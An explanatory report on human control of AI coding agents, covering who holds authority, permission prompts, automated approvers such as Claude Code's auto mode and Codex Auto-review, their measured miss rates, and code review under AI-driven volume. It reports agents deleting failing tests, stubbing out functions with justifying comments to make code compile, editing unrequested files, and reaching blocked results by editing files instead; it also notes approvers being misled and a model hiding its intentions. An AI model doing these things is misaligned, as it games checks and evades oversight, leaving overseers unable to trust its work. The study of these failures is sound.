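# Human control over code-generating AI: who holds authority and how oversight can keep up

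## Coding agents and the decisions people make about them

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks described in ordinary English. Given a task by a programmer, it searches the company's code, edits files, runs commands, tests the result and submits the change. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists Claude Code, Codex, Devin and Cursor's agent mode as examples, and notes that they also install packages and use the network on their own. People at several different companies, most of whom never meet, still decide which agents run, on what code and with what permissions.

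### From suggested lines to hours of work

The first AI coding tools in wide use worked much like the autocomplete on a phone. A programmer typed, the tool proposed the next line or two, and the programmer pressed a key to take the suggestion or kept typing. Suggestions entered the code only when a person accepted them, and each one was short enough to read.

A programmer gives a coding agent a whole task, and the agent may work on it for hours, taking many small steps before anyone looks at a finished result. Depending on its settings, the agent may show a permission prompt, which a person must approve before a given command runs, or it may continue without asking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of programmers in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey said they used agents, and that a smaller follow-up in April 2026 found 59%.

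Google has published the best-known series of figures on how much code AI writes. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on Alphabet's *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024) that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. The share reached 50% in fall 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). All three figures come from Google, which sells the models that produce the code. They also measure only the share of code written, and a company where AI writes three quarters of the code has not necessarily handed over three quarters of the decisions.

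Engineers also handle that code differently now. In 2024 Pichai said that engineers reviewed and accepted it. In April 2026 he still said that engineers approve all of it, but Keegan, in *🤖 75%*, quotes him in the same post describing engineers who are "orchestrating fully autonomous digital task forces". Accepting a suggested line more or less meant reading it, but an engineer can approve what a group of agents built over an afternoon after reading all of it or only the summary at the top. Google's customers seem to be heading the same way. Pichai (2026) wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* that they used to ask whether they could build an agent and now ask "How do we manage thousands of them?"

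### One fix, from request to live system

Suppose an online shop's payment page charges some customers twice. When the page is slow, people press "Pay" again, and the server treats the second press as a second purchase. The fix is perhaps twenty lines of code.

Several of the decisions behind those twenty lines come before any customer complains. A frontier developer (a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the most capable AI models) built the model inside the agent. Its staff chose what the model should refuse and which customers could use it, and they can change or withdraw it later. The maker of the coding tool, which may be the same company or a separate firm that pays for access to the model, chose what the agent does without asking, what a permission prompt shows and how a user interrupts a run.

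The shop is the deploying organisation. Its administrator decides whether the payments team may use the agent, which code it can open and which passwords and keys it holds. The administrator can also confine the agent to a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and systems it can reach. OWASP advises companies not to give coding agents credentials for production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. It also warns that many developers run agents with the developer's own full permissions, in a mode that accepts every action automatically. On a payment page, such an agent could test its repair on real customers' cards.

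Next, a developer takes the complaint and writes the task. "Stop double charges at checkout" leaves open whether to disable the button after one press or have the server reject a repeated payment. Disabling the button is simpler, but it fails if a customer reloads the page. The model fills in whatever the developer leaves out. In practice, most steering happens here. Among the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

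When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A second programmer examines the change (code review) and, if satisfied, merges it into the shared code base. OWASP recommends requiring named reviewers for sensitive files. It also warns that agents routinely change files nobody asked them to touch, so a reviewer focused on the payment button can miss an edit to the scripts that build the whole site.

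In some companies, a person then releases the merged change to production, following a schedule and a checklist. In others, a program releases whatever reviewers merge, so the reviewer also makes the release decision, perhaps without realizing it. If payments start failing after a release, whoever controls releases has to restore the old version.

### Operational authority and accountability

Operational authority is the practical power to direct a coding agent, regardless of formal roles. It consists of five powers: granting the agent access to run on particular code, setting limits on what it may do there, approving particular actions or changes, stopping a run that is under way, and withdrawing something already in use, such as a released fix, the agent's access or the model itself.

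Nobody in the payment example holds all five. The developer can stop the run but cannot take the model off the market. The frontier developer can withdraw the model but has no say over when the shop releases its fix. Job titles are a poor guide to who has authority. A contractor with the administrator's password has a good deal of operational authority over payment changes. A head of engineering whose job description includes approving those changes, but who has no login to the release system and hears of them the next morning, has none.

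*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) uses the same term slightly differently, for a scale from AL0 to AL4 that grades how widely control passes from people to AI. Such a scale can show how much authority people have kept but not which people have it, which matters at least as much for the payment page.

Accountability means having to answer for the outcome. Under OWASP's rule, every AI-generated change needs a human owner, and the developer who accepts and commits the code is responsible for it, even if "the AI wrote it". This works reasonably well inside one team, since everyone knows whom to ask. But it makes one person answer for an outcome that also depended on the model, the tool's defaults, the administrator's settings and the release process. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% of developers worried about being held responsible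 for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs. A company can also affect the outcome without having to answer for it. If a frontier developer withdraws the model halfway through the repair, the shop still has to explain the double charges to its customers.

### What makes control more than formal

The right to approve a change gives a person little control if she cannot judge it. The reviewer of the payment fix needs to see what the agent changed and what it ran, and she needs time to read it. She also needs to know payment code well enough to notice that disabling a button does not help when the page is reloaded, and she needs the power to refuse the change without a manager merging it anyway. Time seems to be the first of these to run short. Half of the developers in the same survey agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully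 understand because rewriting it would take too long. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact share means little, but people seldom make up admissions of this kind.

Philosophers worked on the problem earlier, in the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that a person can be "in the loop" without having control, as when someone presses a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

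The first is *tracking*. A system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons bear on, so that its behaviour would change if they did. The paper's illustration is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but researchers found that it did so by detecting snow in the background. Similarly, OWASP warns that coding agents sometimes get a failing test suite to pass by deleting the test that fails. In the shop's case, the dashboard would turn green while the page went on charging people twice.

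The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how this can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commander is responsible. The commander accepts responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimates the weapon. Neither the programmers nor the commander meet both requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap. Much the same gap can open between the toolmaker's engineers, who know a coding agent's limits, and the shop's reviewer, who accepts responsibility for its code but overestimates the agent.

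On this account, a person can control an agent's work without being close to it. An administrator who understood the agent and set sensible limits a month ago may have more control over the payment fix than a developer who clicks "yes" forty times today.

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people struggle to supervise automated systems, a problem shared by the person clicking to approve a coding agent's actions. Designers of chemical plants and flight decks automated whatever they could and left operators the rest, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it failed. People are bad at watching. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down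 numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is harder still, because skills fade without use and a person needs time to understand what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to gain that understanding.

Her sharpest point is that a person cannot verify the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to approve them. She concluded that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task".

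Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to software, because a pull request can wait for its reviewer, while a chemical process can run out of control as the operator thinks. She observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Her argument is therefore a stronger objection to watching an agent live or answering its prompts one after another than to unhurried review. Her point about skill applies almost unchanged. She noted that automated plants in the early 1980s relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Similarly, most people who review agents' code today learned to judge code by writing it.

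### Five roles for the user

How much of this burden falls on a user depends on how the agent involves them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named after the user's role. The payment fix goes differently at each level.

| User's role | How the payment fix goes | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The developer finds the fault and plans the repair; the agent suggests lines on request | Full control of the work; the agent acts only when the developer invokes it or approves its suggestion |
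| Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide it: the developer writes the server check, the agent writes the tests | The developer can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and writes the repair, and asks whether two identical payments in a minute are ever genuine | The developer can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly |
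| Approver | The agent does everything and stops only when it lacks a password or is about to change live payment settings | The developer can supply what is missing, and say yes or no |
| Observer | The agent finds the fault, repairs it and releases the repair | The developer can read the log and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A toolmaker can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a simple one run unattended all night. So when an agent acts without asking, someone chose to allow it. Usually the toolmaker chooses first, and then an administrator or developer keeps or changes the setting. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the five roles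 and calls for more rigorous governance as autonomy rises.

Feng and colleagues' main worry about the approver is that users will lose interest and rubber-stamp actions they never meant to allow. They add that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. Their definition of a user also includes other AI systems, so a separate model, or automated approver, can allow or block actions in place of a person.

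The scheme describes one user at a time, but the payment fix has several. Its developer may be a collaborator while the person responsible for releases is an observer. Pilot participants in a study by Wu and colleagues also found the five roles slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. On that scale, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, but how closely anybody watches the agent on the payment page may depend more on which developer picked up the complaint than on the kind of work involved.

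### Empty approval and concentrated authority

Human control over coding agents can fail in two different ways. In the first, people approve work they can't judge. The developer, the reviewer and the release manager all sign off the payment fix, though none of them has the time or knowledge to assess it, and the shop keeps charging people twice. The records look the same as if all three had done their jobs, so this failure is hard to detect before something breaks.

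In the second, people have real control, but very few of them hold it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. Their conditions also don't set how many people must share the control, so a fleet of agents that faithfully carried out the wishes of three executives could satisfy both tracking and tracing. A handful of frontier developers decide which of the most capable models exist and who may use them.

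Reducing one of these risks can increase the other. A company that wants to stop approvals without real review may give a single well-informed engineer the power to halt any release. Its decisions will probably improve, but one person will be making all of them. If it spreads approval over a dozen people to avoid that, each of them has good reason to assume that someone else has read the code.

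## Approving an agent's actions: permission prompts and automated approvers

Before the shop's payment fix becomes a pull request, the agent takes many steps that don't appear in the finished code, such as running scripts, downloading packages and perhaps connecting to a database. The developer may have to approve each step, so approval is probably the part of her operational authority she uses most often. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI began to offer an automated approver, a second model that decides in her place.

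### When the tool stops and asks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several permission modes that determine what it may do without asking. According to the *permission modes* page of its documentation, in Manual mode it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, but it can read the project's files without approval.

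On the payment page, the agent might first propose an edit to the checkout code. The developer reviews and accepts it, then accepts the agent's proposed command to run the tests. She can also refuse, or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind, which creates a standing rule. An allow rule lets a command run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command in every mode. A developer tired of approving actions can start her session in bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts and safety checks.

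Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox and needs approval only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. By default, it can read files, edit them within a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The user must approve anything beyond that, even a harmless request to a public website. So Codex would edit the checkout code without a prompt, while Claude Code in Manual mode would ask first. Both would stop for approval before contacting the payment provider's server.

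In either tool, the developer has to judge an action before it happens. Wu and colleagues contrast this with code review, which deals with a finished change. A prompt interrupts the developer mid-task, and she has to predict what a command will do. The command's effects may never show up in the code.

### When a second model decides

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026, as its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced. Every action goes through a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies decides whether the action is allowed. The user's and the company's own rules come first. A narrow allow rule, such as one for the project's test command, still works, but auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code. Next, the program allows read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except for certain protected files.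 Most of the remaining actions go to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job.

For the payment fix, the agent can edit the checkout code unchecked, but the classifier by default blocks it from releasing the repair or altering the production database. The developer can lift many of these blocks by telling the agent that it may go ahead, but she has to name what makes the action dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of the code) is not enough unless she also names the branch, the copy of the code concerned. She can also set limits, such as telling the agent not to release anything until she has looked. Anthropic warns, however, that the classifier reads these limits from the conversation each time, so a limit can be lost when the program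 shortens a long session. She needs a deny rule to guarantee that a limit holds.

The classifier is deliberately given little information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that it receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has opened. The agent therefore can't influence the decision through its explanations, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier also lacks useful context. If the agent proposes to delete a job called "abc123", the classifier has no way to determine whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

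In the first version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the decision in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter, tuned to block when in doubt, checked each action, and only flagged actions went on to a slower stage in which the model reasoned about them. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The reasoning stage reduced that to 0.4%, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic had to choose how many more missed dangerous actions to accept in exchange for fewer interruptions.

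Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question, so the user may regain control for only one answer. In unattended runs, where nobody can answer a prompt, Anthropic's early design ended the program at either limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working.

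OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, followed in April 2026. Its documentation, *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox keeps the same limits, but when Codex asks to cross them, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of a person. This reviewer gets a shortened record of the session, including the results of earlier actions, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. It has more context than Anthropic's classifier, but is presumably also more exposed to misleading text that the main agent has come across. When it denies a request, it gives the main agent its reasons and tells it to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.

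Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can override a denial, but only for one more attempt at exactly the same action. The reviewer model checks that attempt too, and can refuse it again if the policy in force does not let users override that kind of denial.

### How closely people read prompts

The argument for both products is that people who have to approve too many actions stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the most detailed usage data. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, with the prompts off. By June, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves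 some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of careless review by itself, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly careful person would approve nearly all of them. Auto-review, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The gap between approval rates for prompts and plans is better evidence, although the two are not quite comparable. In Claude Code, the option for turning down a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so a rejection is often just the next step in the work. Still, people evidently do push back when the tool shows them a proposal in ordinary language while it is easy to change course.

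Developers admit to some of the inattention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, published in November 2026, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was similar among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code (61%) and everyone else (67%), and a difference that small could easily be chance.

How closely developers reviewed an action depended somewhat on its type. Only 21% often let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without a close look, compared with 36% for connections to the internet or outside services. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long each person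 had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not compensate with other safeguards.

Wu and colleagues point out that approving an action without reading it closely is not always a mistake, because a familiar, harmless command hardly needs close reading. Also, when a question covers seven types of action, many people will report doing this for at least one of them. Inspecting diffs, the line-by-line record of what an agent has changed, might be a remedy. Developers who did so also looked more closely at several of the riskier actions before approving them, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

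In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked more directly how people deal with permission prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the point of working faster.

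In the same survey, 76.6% said they checked a request more closely if it would write or delete something or give the agent more privileges, and 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. They described themselves as skimming routine requests and slowing down for dangerous ones, which would be sensible if they could tell the two apart while skimming.

Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Policies that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model.

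### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

The largest direct comparison of people with an automated approver is in the same August post by Anthropic. The company hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

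The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode had allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode stopped it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
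| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the shop had used both checks and blocked any command that either one refused, it would have stopped 943 commands. Adding a person to auto mode would raise the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and that person would have to answer every prompt.

In this test, people did worse on the commands that auto mode missed. Testers stopped only 5.2% of those (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of the commands that auto mode also stopped. If their errors had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

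Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after fifty or more prompts. This fits Bainbridge's objection to watching an automated process live. But testers approved most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may have assumed that a test environment held nothing worth protecting.

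That second possibility is a serious limit of the study. The testers were not working on their own code or on real projects, and a developer whose own customers' payment records are at stake may well read more carefully. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic also paid for the study and sells the product that did well in it. It has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, too, since it says that among business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. A check can always catch more harmful commands by blocking more commands overall, and the post gives no figure for how many harmless ones auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

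These objections probably can't reverse a gap of 800 to 6, but they do limit the finding to an average person clicking through prompts in a project that isn't hers.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages describe flagged sessions only, so they are not rates of harm across all sessions. Users also chose their own modes, so the difference could partly reflect differences in the work the two groups did or in why their sessions were flagged.

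Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, accepted the main point that asking people to click "OK" every few steps was clearly not going to make them safe. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's larger claims about resisting attacks.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

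The testers' commands were clearly dangerous. Real trouble is often less obvious, and the miss rate (the share of harmful actions that a check fails to stop) is then higher. For its earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Either an employee had denied the action at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards. The first version of auto mode missed 17% of them, about nine cases. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

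In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For instance, it treated "Clean up the PR" (the pull request) as permission to force-push, which the user had never mentioned. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had turned all checks off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. This does not contradict the August results, which compared auto mode with how people usually behave, a much lower standard than careful review.

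In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested auto mode on hard cases. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the request left open which things the agent should touch, how far the effects could spread or how risky the job was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of those it should have stopped.

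Many of these never reached the classifier, because 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command for a job was not available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The miss rate was highest in clean-up tasks, at 92.9%.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it evaluated. It blocked 29.7% of those it should have blocked and 31.9% of those it should have allowed, so its verdicts on these tasks were no better than chance. The researchers had to judge what each user had authorised, and because the requests were deliberately vague, others could disagree with some of those judgements. But the classifier's results would probably still be poor if a fair number of the judgements were changed.

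| Test | What the approver had to judge | Approver tested | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping its task | Auto-review with GPT-5.4 Thinking, April 2026 | 9.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Auto mode in 2026, version not stated | 11.0% |
| Anthropic | 52 real cases of overreach | First version of auto mode, with Sonnet 4.6 | 17% |
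| Ji and colleagues | 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | Auto mode within eleven days of its launch | 81.0% |

Most of this spread seems to come from differences in the kind of case tested. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% to different workloads and do not regard the results as contradictory. The classifier has also changed since they submitted their paper on 4 April. Anthropic now gives it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work, and the default classifier is now the newer Claude Sonnet 5. The 81.0% therefore can't be taken as the miss rate of today's product.

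According to Anthropic's current documentation, however, ordinary file edits in the project folder still skip the classifier. Anthropic explains that a team can review these edits later and undo them through version control, the system that stores every earlier state of the code. This works for the checkout page, but less well for a file that another program acts on as soon as it changes. The classifier does now check some edits later, when the agent submits them, such as a change to a release script that would send passwords to a new destination.

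The misunderstood tasks in the survey by Wu and colleagues suggest that vague requests such as "Stop double charges at checkout" are not rare either. A company whose developers write short, loose instructions should expect a miss rate above 11%, closer to the rates at the difficult end of the table.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use of Auto-review with 10,000 Codex actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

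The drop from 720 interruptions to three is striking, but the illustration does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes or whether any of the 9,280 unreviewed actions did harm. To assess safety, OpenAI relied on separate tests, most of which used synthetic cases, because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to learn much from. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped its task.

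OpenAI's own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and the company does not expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees. It adds that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. Outside researchers have also reported successful attacks on Anthropic's auto mode, although none of 720 attempts succeeded in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from another firm.

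Both products judge an action before it happens, mainly from the command and the conversation around it. *Shall We Approve?*, a paper from October 2026, proposes an approver that weighs the consequences of commands and undoes any it refuses, and compares this approver with auto mode.

### Who chose the approver

Anthropic made the initial decision to hand approvals to a model for most Claude Code users. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. Large companies on the Enterprise plan had to opt in at that stage, so that their administrators had time to consider the change.

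As of December 2026, Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, including Enterprise, from version 2.1.283 of the program onwards. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. An Enterprise customer that never discussed the matter may therefore have an automated approver because its developers updated the program.

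Administrators can set a different starting mode for the whole organisation, but a developer can still switch to auto mode with a keystroke during a session unless administrators disable it altogether. They can also leave auto mode on and add ask rules, which require a person to approve certain commands, such as any that touch the payment system. According to Anthropic's list of changes, since 31 October, settings that the program fetches from Anthropic's servers for Team and Enterprise users take effect without the individual developer's approval. OpenAI also lets a company replace part of Auto-review's policy, and the company's version takes precedence over a developer's.

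Anthropic keeps considerable authority whatever the administrator decides. It writes the classifier's fixed instructions and default rules, and supplies the model that applies them. In many sessions the check now runs on Anthropic's own servers, and the company can switch auto mode off remotely. The developer remains responsible for the code under rules such as OWASP's, even if she never saw the command that caused a problem. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

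The shop's administrator could follow that advice and require a prompt for every command that reaches the payment database. She could also turn auto mode off for everyone. But if she leaves it on, she cannot change how many times the classifier must refuse an agent before the program prompts a person. Anthropic has fixed the limits at three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

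## Reviewing code when agents write most of it

When the agent finishes the payment fix, it opens a pull request and a second programmer reviews the change. Unlike a permission prompt, a pull request can wait until she has time to read it, so code review should be the stronger form of human control. But agents have put code review under strain because they produce changes much faster than people can read them.

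### What code review is for

Code review began as a formal inspection, with meetings and assigned roles. Most teams now do it in writing. One or two colleagues read the diff, leave comments, and approve the change or ask for another version. They look for bugs, such as a server that accepts the same payment twice, and for code that works today but will be hard to change later. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that most of the issues reviewers raise are of the second kind, which programmers call maintainability issues.

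Review also spreads knowledge of the system. Whoever reviews the payment fix learns how the checkout handles repeated requests and can repair it when the author is on holiday. Review also makes a second person share the decision, so no programmer can single-handedly change how the shop takes money. An AI reviewer can look for bugs, but when it approves a change, nobody else at the shop learns about the checkout or takes responsibility for the change.

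### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

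AI accounts for only part of the increase. By comparing each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated a gain of 1.46 times. Using two other methods, they estimated that adopting AI had an average effect of only 14% to 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They argue that these methods understate a gain that grows as people use the tools more. They also checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, and found that the typical pull request had become larger.

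He and colleagues call their results an "upper envelope", meaning that they are close to the most a company could hope for, not an average. The company was young and keen on AI, did not cap spending on AI tools, and had a lot of new code. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44%. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. A bank with thirty-year-old systems should therefore expect much less.

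The number of pull requests across the company more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
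| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Because the total number of changes grew so much, these shares imply that the number with a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. So people at the company did more reviewing than before but still fell behind. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, since a small, correct change may need no comment, but it leaves no evidence that the reading took place.

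The code did not visibly get worse. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of pull requests that were never merged rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality anyway, because the company had changed who or what decides on a merge. Reverts, in which a programmer undoes a change after merging it, are better evidence, and their share fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. For example, a bug that made the payment page charge one customer in ten thousand twice could easily last for months without anyone reverting the change that caused it.

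Evidence from elsewhere is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the median gap between these and AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. But human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all pull requests, including those that people wrote themselves. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people produced with AI received no comment or review from anyone else. Developers with little stake in a project got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did.

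### Half a million lines in eleven days

Sometimes people can't realistically read every line. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust, mainly because Rust rules out many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments (Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). The translation took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once and one engineer supervising.

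If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour (an assumed rate, for illustration), reading the original code once would take about 1,340 hours, or eight months of full-time work. The finished change added just over a million lines, which would take another 2,500 hours to read.

Sumner put much of his own effort into the process that produced the code. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, had it write the results up as a guide, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others, in separate sessions, looked for faults. These reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections.

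The new program also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run against both the old program and the new one. Sumner reports that the team skipped or deleted none of the tests, and that he confirmed they were running before he merged the change.

When something went wrong repeatedly, Sumner changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. At one point, when asked to make the code compile (turn into a form the computer can run), Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify them. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. He also read a lot of the code himself alongside the original and checked whether the AI reviewers caught the differences.

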